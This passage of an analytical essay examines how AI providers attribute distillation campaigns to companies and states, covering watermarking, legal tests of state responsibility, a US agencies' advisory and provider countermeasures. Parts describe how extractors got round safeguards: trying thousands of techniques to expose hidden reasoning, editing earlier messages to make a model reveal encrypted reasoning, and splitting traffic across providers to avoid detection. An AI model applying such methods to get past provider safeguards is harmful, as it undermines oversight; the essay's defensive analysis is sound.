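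These results hold when the provider doesn't know which of its outputs the student learned from, as when a client hides among a proxy network's other customers. The test is much stronger if the provider does know. With 5 per cent of the training text marked, the typical *p*-value fell from about one in a million to less than 1 in 10³⁰ when a tenth of the test text came from the student's training data. Correctly identifying a cluster of accounts can therefore help a provider find traces in the model, if it kept its replies to those accounts.

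The formula can also produce extreme false alarms. Sander and colleagues gave marked prompts to a model that had not been trained on watermarked text, and counted green tokens that it might have copied from them. The average *p*-value was below 1 in 10³⁰. Excluding sequences that already appeared in the prompt solved the problem. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) identifies another cause. A provider might, for example, write several versions of an answer and keep the one with the highest share of green tokens. This selects passages where the natural next word was green, so a model with a similar style would also seem to favour green tokens, even if it had never been trained on the provider's text.

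Newer designs aim to make the mark easier for a student model to learn or less damaging to the text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark from Meta that passes to students through distillation and does not slow the model down. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in student to choose the tokens that would be most detectable after training. Earlier marks often had to make the answers noticeably worse before a student would learn them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the reasoning traces instead. In experiments, this made the traces less useful for training and left a mark that could be detected in students with almost no false alarms.

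### A separate key for each cluster

If every customer's text carries the same watermark, a match shows only that a model learned from the provider's outputs. A provider could narrow down the source by giving each suspicious cluster of accounts its own watermark key. If a rival model later favoured the green tokens of cluster 7's key but not those of any other key, its training data would very probably have included replies sent to cluster 7.

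The closest published experiment, in *Leave No TRACE* (2025), used a different key to mark each dataset rather than each account. A model trained on a marked medical dataset and a marked maths dataset gave *p*-values of 3.2 × 10⁻¹²⁹ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ when tested with the two correct keys, and values near 1 with the wrong keys.

Trying many keys increases the risk of a false match. If a provider tests an innocent model with 1,000 keys, about ten will reach a *z* of 2.3 by chance. To keep the risk of any false match at 1 per cent, the provider would have to require a *z* of about 4.3. A model that produces 26 per cent green tokens would reach that threshold after about 34,000 tokens. The signal would be weaker if the operator had collected its data through many clusters, because each key would mark only a small part of the training text.

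*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026), a paper on image watermarking, objects to giving each user a separate key because someone who finds a marked image doesn't know which key to try. This is a serious problem for a service with millions of users, but less so for a provider with a few hundred suspicious clusters. A provider could also use one key for everybody and hide a short code for the cluster in the watermark. Sander and colleagues recovered such codes of 8 to 32 bits from a student model's output. An 8-bit code can distinguish 256 clusters, and longer codes cover more but are harder to read.

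No provider appears to have reported using a separate key for each cluster. Rawat and colleagues say providers' defences rely mainly on request metadata. A provider that did use such keys would have good reason not to disclose this, since operators who knew could rewrite the replies before training on them.

### Why a match does not identify the sender

A laboratory can train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude a request. People post chatbot answers on forums, in articles and in public code, where any company that collects web pages will pick them up. Workers paid to write training examples may paste in a chatbot's answers without telling the laboratory. Researchers also publish datasets of model outputs. A laboratory may also train on another company's open model that had already learned from Claude.

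A strong watermark signal makes it less likely that the laboratory trained on marked text by accident, because a few forum posts would rarely produce one. But its strength depends on how much marked text the laboratory used and how it trained on it, not on who queried the provider's model. Resold transcripts, such as those Anthropic says SenseTime bought, could produce as strong a signal as transcripts from the laboratory's own campaign.

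Using a separate key for each cluster would rule out most of the web as a source, but not conversations sold by proxy operators. Suppose cluster 7 is a proxy network with 3,000 ordinary customers, and a released model carries that cluster's mark. The laboratory that trained the model may have sent requests through the network, or bought other customers' conversations from its operator. If one of those customers published a large collection of Claude's answers, the laboratory could also have downloaded it for free. The value of *z* could be the same in all three cases.

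The provider would need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as payments from the laboratory to the operator or requests containing the laboratory's own code.

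## When a company's activity is attributed to a state

Payments or internal code may show that a laboratory in Beijing ran an extraction campaign, but not that the Chinese government had any part in it. Officials and journalists often move from "a Chinese company" to "China" without specifying which of four claims they are making:

- The company is based in China.
- The Chinese government knew about the campaign.
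- The government tolerated or encouraged it.
- The government directed it.

A business register is enough to show where a company is based. To show that the government knew about the campaign, an investigator would need something like a company's report to a ministry or an intercepted conversation between officials. To show tolerance, the investigator would also need evidence that officials could have stopped the campaign and chose not to. Encouragement might be a grant for copying American models, and direction would normally involve an order.

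A government that directs a campaign must know about it, so the probability that it directed the campaign can't be higher than the probability that it knew. But a government can encourage a campaign without knowing about it. If a ministry rewards laboratories for catching up with American models, some may copy those models without telling the ministry. "The government" is also a loose term, because an official in a city technology office may know about a campaign that no minister has heard of.

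### The legal test for direction or control

The Articles on State Responsibility (2001) set out when international law treats a private party's conduct as a state's. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote the Articles. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what a person or group does "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state.

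The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In 1986 it ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The court held the United States responsible for its own part in the conflict but not for the contras' crimes against civilians, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed those crimes. In 1999, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test for organised armed groups, "overall control", which required only that the state support the group and help plan or coordinate its military activities. The International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007, when it considered Serbia's responsibility for the Srebrenica genocide.

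Suppose a Chinese ministry gives a laboratory money and chips and tells it to match Claude within a year. The laboratory's managers then decide to collect Claude's answers through 5,000 false accounts. Under the strict test, the ministry's support would not make the campaign an act of the Chinese state, but it would be one if the ministry had ordered the laboratory to collect the answers.

Neither state ownership of a company nor the state's power to give it orders is enough to satisfy Article 8. When Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, it argued that Chinese law could compel them to cooperate with intelligence services. That may be a good reason to refuse them as customers, but it is not evidence that officials used this power in any particular campaign.

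A state can also become responsible afterwards, under Article 11, if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The court found no proof that militants were acting for Iran when they seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. But the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided that it should continue. A government that only defends its companies against criticism has not adopted their conduct.

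A campaign attributed to a state violates international law only if it also breaches an obligation that state owes, usually to another state. An operator who violates Anthropic's terms breaches a contract with a private company, so even if somebody proved that Beijing had directed a campaign, lawyers would still have to identify the international rule Beijing had broken.

Governments can publicly accuse another government without meeting any of these tests. Their usual labels, such as "state-sponsored", have no fixed legal meaning, so readers must infer from the wording and the evidence how much state involvement the accuser alleges.

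### The American agencies' advisory

The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. The NSA (National Security Agency) intercepts foreign communications, and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) helps protect American networks. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

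American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies used the word this way, they left a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the Chinese government did not know. They may have used it more loosely, because the directive that sets this scale is for intelligence agencies, and CISA is not one.

The estimate for knowledge also limits how probable direction can be:

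*P*(directed) = *P*(knew) × *P*(directed | knew)

If there is a 70 per cent chance that the government knew about the campaign, and governments that know about such campaigns direct one in ten of them, the chance that it directed this one is 7 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the agencies give no figure to replace it. Their estimate implies only that the chance that the government directed the campaign is at most 80 per cent.

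It is also unclear whether "likely" applies to each company or to all six together. If the government had a 70 per cent chance of knowing about each company's campaign, and these chances were independent, it would almost certainly know about at least one, but the chance that it knew about all six would be only 12 per cent. If its knowledge came from a single briefing on the whole industry, that chance could be as high as 70 per cent.

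The agencies describe the Chinese government's knowledge in two ways. Their summary links its awareness to the six companies' extraction of tokens. Their passage on attribution says that the Chinese AI industry as a whole turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy", likely with the government's knowledge. An official could have learned from a newspaper in January 2025 that American companies suspected DeepSeek of distillation, without knowing about any false account. After Anthropic's announcement in February 2026, every interested government knew at least about the allegations. The claim of awareness would be much more informative if the agencies had said who knew, when, and about which campaign.

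| Claim | What the agencies offer |
|---|---|
| The companies are based in China | The names of all six, with full registered names for four |
| The government knew | An estimate of "likely", without a date, an official or a source |
| The government tolerated or encouraged the campaigns | Nothing explicit in the summary or the opening passage on attribution |
| The government directed the campaigns | No such allegation in either passage |

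Reporters disagreed about how far the accusation went. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the Chinese government's awareness as an inference and notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that the agencies alleged awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, however, says the agencies described a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. Tacit encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, since a government can know about a practice without approving of it.

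The same agencies use stronger language about hackers. In August, CISA (2025) announced a joint advisory with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners about "state-sponsored" Chinese groups that had broken into networks around the world. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and partners, 2026), which came out one month after the distillation advisory, concerns hackers who had help from Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company. The FBI's director said in 2024 that the company's chairman had publicly admitted gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies.

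The agencies therefore had stronger phrases available and probably chose the weaker one deliberately. Agencies from six other countries also signed the October advisory. The distillation advisory has only American authors, so it provides no foreign confirmation of what Beijing knew, though the other countries may not have been asked to sign it.

### Models that did not yet exist

Outsiders cannot check what Chinese officials knew, but they can check some of the advisory's dates. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the models on the list came out later:

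| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1's release? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
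| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI released no models with exactly those names, so the agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini (July 2024) or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 (April 2025). DeepSeek could have used only two of the remaining ten models to train the original R1.

DeepSeek did reuse the names V3 and R1. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies counted V3.2 as V3, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. But it would have had to keep collecting answers until at least the end of September, well after mid-2025, so no interpretation makes both the dates and the list correct.

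The most likely explanation is an editing mistake. The agencies may have had a list of everything DeepSeek distilled over a longer period and attached it to the wrong dates and models. The main accusation against DeepSeek would still stand, but such a mistake is a reason for more caution about claims that outsiders cannot check, including the one about the Chinese government.

The mistake also weakens the agencies' argument about the cost of training V3. They call DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But V3 was finished in December 2024, so answers from Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 cannot have been part of its cost. The figure did exclude other expenses, as DeepSeek said when it published the number, but most of the models listed are irrelevant to whether stolen data was one of them.

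The agencies' list for Moonshot mixes sources that the company allegedly reached by evading restrictions with at least one that it was permitted to use, GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Moonshot could distil it on its own computers without false accounts.

### The White House's accusations

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He attributed them to "foreign entities, principally based in China", in the passage Lawfare quotes. This describes where the entities are based but does not mention the Chinese government. Yet many news outlets reported the memo as an accusation against the country, including Axios in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese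 embassy also treated it as one, calling the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, a week after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. He alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Both men accused the company, but neither alleged in these remarks that Beijing was behind it.

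Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that the company must have set a world record by training a new model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two weeks is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. But developers usually train a model on another model's answers near the end of the process, and this step can take only days. Moonshot could therefore have trained a nearly finished K3 on some of Fable's answers, though it could not have built K3 around Fable in that time.

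In September, the three agencies repeated the accusation and wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month does not support this. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and that case is probably Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes Zhipu's attempts to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic mentions Opus but not Fable, although its count of Moonshot's exchanges covers May to July.

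Several explanations could reconcile the two accounts. Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, the agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Anthropic may have left something out. The agencies may also have taken the claim from Kratsios, in which case their advisory would not be independent confirmation. K3's writing strongly resembles Claude's, but this does not show which account is right, because the detectors that found the resemblance were identifying the company, not the version of Claude.

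### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory's accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies.

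The ministry defended distillation in general, which the agencies had already accepted as legitimate. Its reply, as Xinhua reported it, did not address the false accounts and proxy networks, or whether the government knew about them. The comparison with American companies also depends on how those companies got the answers. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights under licences that permit distillation, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using distillation to build competing models.

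The reply is some evidence that Beijing tolerates distillation now, since the ministry threatened to retaliate on the companies' behalf. It is weak evidence of what officials knew or wanted in 2025, because a government might well defend its leading companies against foreign sanctions after learning about their conduct from the news. The reply also does not meet the test in Article 11, because the ministry neither admitted that the campaigns took place nor adopted them as its own.

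### Links between the companies and the government

Much of the published evidence for closer ties concerns what happens after a company has built its models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of sanctions, collects much of it. Researchers have found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and American officials have said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services.

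The contracts are weak evidence about DeepSeek itself, because it publishes its weights and a military supplier can use them without asking the company. The officials' statement is stronger evidence because it concerns the company's own choices. But even a company that willingly helps the army may collect its training data without the army's involvement. The contracts and the statement show that the military benefits from DeepSeek's work, but they don't show that the military ordered the campaigns.

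Just Security also cites US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, which concluded that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Such a strategy is weak evidence that officials encouraged anyone to open false accounts. It gives the government a motive to tolerate distillation, but it would equally lead the government to fund universities, build data centres and train engineers.

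Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government did not direct Moonshot's and DeepSeek's activity. If Anthropic is right, both companies forwarded requests containing Chinese police and military data to Claude. If the government had directed this, it would have been giving its own secrets to an American company. China's internet regulator began investigating both companies after Anthropic published its findings, which also suggests that the regulator had not approved the forwarding, though another part of the government could have known about it. The argument does not extend to campaigns like Alibaba's, where Anthropic describes no forwarding of customers' data.

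### State employees among a relay's customers

A state can also be connected to suspicious traffic because someone who works for it is using the model. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The figure counts projects, not people, accounts or government operations.

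In a country where the state runs most universities, a researcher who asks Claude to improve a paragraph works for the state but probably isn't acting on its instructions. Someone at a military research institute is in a different legal position, because the armed forces are an organ of the state. Under Article 4, what members of a state organ do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if nobody ordered it. A provider mainly has to prove who such a user is. For a private company such as Moonshot, it would also have to prove that the state instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct.

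Relays make customers' identities hard to prove. One customer drafted a grant application for a state-associated laboratory on a relay account that had a randomly generated email address and connected through servers in the United States. Anthropic could identify the laboratory only from the text of the application. If Anthropic had attributed the whole account to the state, it would have been wrong about the dozen or more other customers who used it.

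Another platform sold access to dozens of researchers, some with ties to military institutions. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. This persistence is weak evidence of state backing, because commercial proxy networks recover just as quickly. Anthropic describes the researchers as the platform's customers, which would make the operator a business with clients at state institutions.

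Forwarding can create a false link to a state. Anthropic considers the Kimi user likely affiliated with the Chinese military, but that user had chosen a Chinese model, and Moonshot sent the request to Claude. An analyst who saw military surveillance data arrive through Moonshot's account pool might conclude that the military was using the pool, or even running it. The same reasoning would have linked DeepSeek's traffic to Russia, because one of the forwarded users was handling data for a Russian defence agency.

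In some cases outside distillation, Anthropic did judge how closely a user was tied to a government. One operation used Claude to write briefings about dissidents for Chinese officials. Anthropic concluded with medium confidence that the author was a contractor with government clients rather than a government office, even though the briefings recommended measures that only a state could carry out. It was surer that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, a judgment it made with high confidence.

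A group of Russian freelancers who used Claude for military software said they had received money from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the group was not a state entity. Even if the claim was true, funding alone would not make the group's work an act of the Russian state under the strict reading of Article 8.

The evidence was much stronger for 16 accounts that Anthropic connected to two Iranian units. The company found signs that the users were responding to tasks set by senior government officials, and concluded with high confidence that the units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Evidence of such tasks could support a claim that the state directed the activity. Anthropic reports no such evidence for the distillation campaigns.

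## What providers and governments do with an attribution

A provider can close an account without knowing which company is behind it, let alone whether a government approved. Other responses require a name. Mistakes also cost more as the response becomes harsher. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to an extraction campaign, *b* the benefit of acting if it does, and *h* the harm of acting if it doesn't. On average, acting is worthwhile if

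*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

Suppose stopping a campaign account is worth 20 units, and *p* is the probability that an account belongs to a campaign. An identity check that would cause an honest customer 1 unit of harm is justified once *p* reaches about 5 per cent. A ban that would cause an honest business 180 units of harm is justified only when *p* is above 90 per cent.

Roughly in order of the proof they need, the main responses are:

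| Response | What has to be shown | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Signs of possible abuse | The provider |
| Blocked requests, account ban | The account is extracting outputs or breaking another rule | The provider |
| Ban on a whole organisation | The organisation runs or uses the accounts | The provider |
| Public naming | The same, well enough to withstand a denial | The provider |
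| Export or financial sanctions | For the American export blacklist, "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests | The executive branch |
| Lawsuit | The company more likely than not broke a contract or a law | A civil court |
| Prosecution | Every element of a crime, beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal court |

The government needs less proof to blacklist a company than Anthropic would need to win a lawsuit against it, even though losing access to American chips could hurt the company far more than paying damages.

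### Banning accounts and banning organisations

Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy networks. It then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so that it can act against everything the organisation uses. Banning the accounts one at a time would give the operator time to replace them and work out how Anthropic detected them.

However, at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each week that Anthropic spent mapping the network before banning it would have given Alibaba about 20 million more exchanges. Mapping can also miss part of the network. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. If Anthropic had banned both at once, Alibaba would have needed to find new accounts before continuing.

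Fast bans can partly make up for an incomplete map. Anthropic has reported that its classifiers often ban a distillation account within two hours of its joining a campaign. At Alibaba's peak rate of about 857 exchanges per account per day, an account that lasted two hours would deliver about 71. Alibaba would have needed around 42,000 new accounts a day to collect 3 million exchanges a day. The phone checks would cost only about $11,000 a day at American prices, but finding that many working cards and identities every day would be much harder. Alibaba could use each account more heavily during its two hours, but that would make the accounts easier to spot.

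Publicly naming companies has not obviously deterred them. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and accused all three again in September. Its count for DeepSeek rose from about 150,000 exchanges in the first accusation to more than 12.1 million, over two weeks of July, in the second. Its count for Moonshot rose from 3.4 million to more than 23 million. Better detection may explain part of these increases. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June. Anthropic's later count for Alibaba runs into July, so neither the accusation nor the earlier enforcement seems to have ended the campaign.

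Stronger safeguards on one model can also push an extraction campaign to other models. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable, for example, led Zhipu to switch to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model.

### Identity checks and wrongful bans

Anthropic can require a user to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Agents already recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks, but an operator who needs thousands of new accounts a day would struggle to recruit enough. The check is therefore more effective against large pools of short-lived accounts than against a small, carefully used pool.

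Verifying the account holder works less well when the account is stolen. The real owner can pass the check, and the thief can keep using the key unless the verification request prompts the owner to look at the account's activity. Banning the account would stop the thief but also cut off the victim, and possibly an app that the victim's customers rely on.

Honest users face other problems. Some have no suitable document or don't want to give an AI company a photograph of their passport. The provider also has to protect the sensitive records it collects. OpenAI's location checks can lock out customers who are travelling.

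The scale of wrongful bans is hard to judge. Anthropic says its classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. If that is a share of innocent accounts, it could still mean up to 1,000 mistaken bans for every million. Anthropic didn't say in its September report how many banned distillation accounts it later restored. The number of wrongful bans in OpenAI's July case is also unclear. According to Johnson, OpenAI banned "offending accounts" after finding 15,000 suspicious users, although it wasn't sure that all their activity was related.

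If a provider attributes a cluster of accounts to the wrong company and bans the whole organisation, it may cut off hundreds of employees who had nothing to do with the suspicious requests. An appeal gives the company a chance to correct the error, but only if the provider explains the accusation in enough detail for the company to answer it. When the attribution is right, the same detail may help whoever ran the accounts avoid detection next time.

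#### Keeping conversations as evidence

Investigators need old conversations to compare accounts and check a disputed ban, but under zero data retention the provider doesn't keep them. Some customers want zero data retention because they handle medical records or legal advice, and others want it to hide misuse.

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that safe access to sensitive material requires both checks on users' institutions and some data retention. The argument is persuasive for requests about dangerous viruses, where one conversation may matter a great deal. It is weaker for distillation, because a provider can often detect an extraction campaign from volume, timing and payments without keeping every user's conversations. A provider could also store conversations only after flagging an account, though it would lose the evidence of how the campaign began.

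Retention also exposes people who broke no rule. To establish what Moonshot and DeepSeek were doing, Anthropic had to examine requests the two companies had forwarded from their users, who had never chosen to share them with Anthropic.

### Making the answers less useful

Providers can also change what a suspected extractor receives. These defences work even if the provider never finds out who the extractor is, but some affect every customer.

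Summarised reasoning is less useful for training a student model, but also for a programmer who gets a wrong answer, since the mistake may be in a step that the summary leaves out. Operators have worked hard to recover the full text. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Even if only one technique in 1,000 worked, a trial of that size would be expected to find about 12. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can therefore still fail if an operator can make thousands of attempts and reuse a technique that works.

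Anthropic introduced its next measure, preserved thinking, with Fable 5.1. It prevents new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning. A developer's software normally sends the earlier messages in a conversation back to the provider with each new request, so it can also change them. Extractors made such changes to get Claude to reveal its encrypted reasoning.

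Honest developers also edit earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation and save money. Restricting only new accounts protects products that already depend on such editing, but it also makes older accounts more valuable to operators. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also strengthened the isolation between its models. OpenAI fixed the flaw that the July campaign had exploited. Neither company has published how much reasoning operators obtained before and after these changes.

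#### Altered answers for suspected extractors

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions in their September advisory. The first was to improve detection, watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. The second, and most contentious, was to "subtly alter responses" for suspected extractors so that the answers are less useful to them. The third was to share intelligence between organisations.

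Altered answers have one advantage over a ban, because an operator that receives slightly worse answers may go on paying for them and train on poor data, while a banned operator knows at once that it needs another account.

Altered outputs can also reach innocent customers. When campaign accounts are rare, most of the accounts that a detector flags may be innocent. A wrongly banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal, but a customer who gets subtly altered code may put it into a hospital's booking system without learning that the provider suspected anything.

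The agencies themselves report that Chinese laboratories run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A laboratory with thousands of similar answers can compare them and discard the odd ones, which an individual user with one answer usually can't do. If laboratories filter answers this way, altering them would harm a wrongly suspected customer more than the intended target.

The evidence a provider needs before altering an account's answers depends on what it alters. Removing intermediate steps or rewording the reasoning can make an answer less useful for training without making it wrong, as Ma, Yeoh and colleagues' experiments with rewritten reasoning traces suggest. A provider that deliberately added mistakes would need much stronger evidence about each account, probably as much as it would need for a ban.

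### What providers share with one another

Each provider sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own models. In Zhipu's cybersecurity campaign, one provider saw someone practising security exercises, and Anthropic saw someone marking them. The studio behind the fake dating profiles also divided its work, using Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short replies.

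Splitting a campaign among providers also makes it harder to detect statistically. In the comparison of traffic windows, a campaign's signal is proportional to the square of its share of the traffic. If an operator splits its requests evenly among three providers of equal size, its share at each falls to a third and the signal to a ninth. Combining the three providers' traffic would not restore the share, because it would also triple the innocent traffic. Providers gain more by sharing specific clues that each can search for in its own records, such as a server address or an unusual registration pattern.

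The agencies want this comparison to include cloud platforms and aggregators, because operators spread requests across them. Some companies already share information. OpenAI found that other companies' models had the flaw used in the July campaign, and sent information about it to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic told other AI laboratories about the dating studio, and told Apple and Google how the studio's apps evaded their reviews.

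Competition law limits what providers share with each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that the Forum's members still shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. Courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of technical warnings, since they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. But company lawyers have to consider each exchange separately, which takes time, and an account may last only hours.

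Clearer rules have a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a statement covering distillation. Senators tried to go further by adding an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

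A broad exemption would carry its own risks. If providers exchange lists of suspected customers, one company's mistake can cut an innocent business off from every leading model. Providers could also use security as an excuse to refuse a customer who competes with all of them. They can avoid much of this danger, and keep their judgements somewhat independent, if they instead share technical clues and each make their own decision.

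Providers also have commercial reasons to be cautious about warning each other. A useful warning may reveal which of a provider's defences failed, who its customers are or how many accounts got past its checks. A rival may benefit from that knowledge even if it also uses the warning to block an operator.

### Contracts, computer access and trade secrets

A provider may find it hard to sue a laboratory for breach of contract, which looks like the simplest claim because the terms forbid false registration and training competing models. The party that accepted the terms may be a proxy operator using an invented name. The provider would then have to show that the operator acted for the laboratory or that the laboratory encouraged the breach. A laboratory that only bought stored conversations may never have accepted the terms.

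The provider would also have to show what the breach cost it. It might know how many tokens it supplied, but it would struggle to estimate how many customers it lost because a rival's model improved. During the lawsuit, the laboratory could demand to see how the provider linked the accounts, and providers have declined to publish that information. If the provider won, it would still need to collect the money from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

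The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, covers unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was improper. By that reasoning, a genuine customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has probably broken only a contract. Someone who enters with a stolen key, or opens accounts under false names after a ban, is in a much weaker position. For that reason, Just Security, in its case for sanctions, says this law may be a more direct fit than trade-secret law.

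A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A provider sends ordinary answers to anyone who pays, so it would struggle to call them secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because the provider encrypts it and withholds it from customers. It is still an open legal question whether model outputs can qualify.

State involvement matters in a prosecution in a way that it doesn't for a ban. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a separate offence to steal trade secrets intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the accused intended or knew, but they would not need to prove that the government ordered the theft. For any of these crimes, they would also have to identify individuals, who could avoid trial by staying in China.

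### The case for sanctions and its critics

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled American goods and technology. Officials can add a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has taken part in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They can use classified evidence and don't have to prove a crime.

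The argument for using it is that the laboratories lose almost nothing from bans compared with what they gain. Just Security proposes three stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and normally refuse licences to supply them. A presidential order would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, and would freeze the assets of proxy operators and of individuals directly involved. If the campaigns continued, the government would block nearly all dealings with the laboratories and threaten foreign companies that helped them. At each stage, the government would state what the laboratories had to do to get the measures lifted.

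This plan affects the proxy operators, whereas account bans barely affect them. The proposal for individuals is riskier, because an engineer may have been following orders, and a name on an account is sometimes weak evidence of who used it.

Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt the first stage. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributed to it more than 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July 2026. The listing had a different purpose and offered Zhipu no reward for leaving Claude alone, so it doesn't prove that a targeted threat would fail. But a laboratory that can't buy enough chips has more reason to copy skills that take a lot of computing to develop. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

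China could also retaliate against sanctions, most seriously by limiting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. American cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and businesses that have built products on Chinese open models might not know whether they could keep using them. Even if sanctions completely blocked the named laboratories, others could still learn from the models those laboratories have already published.

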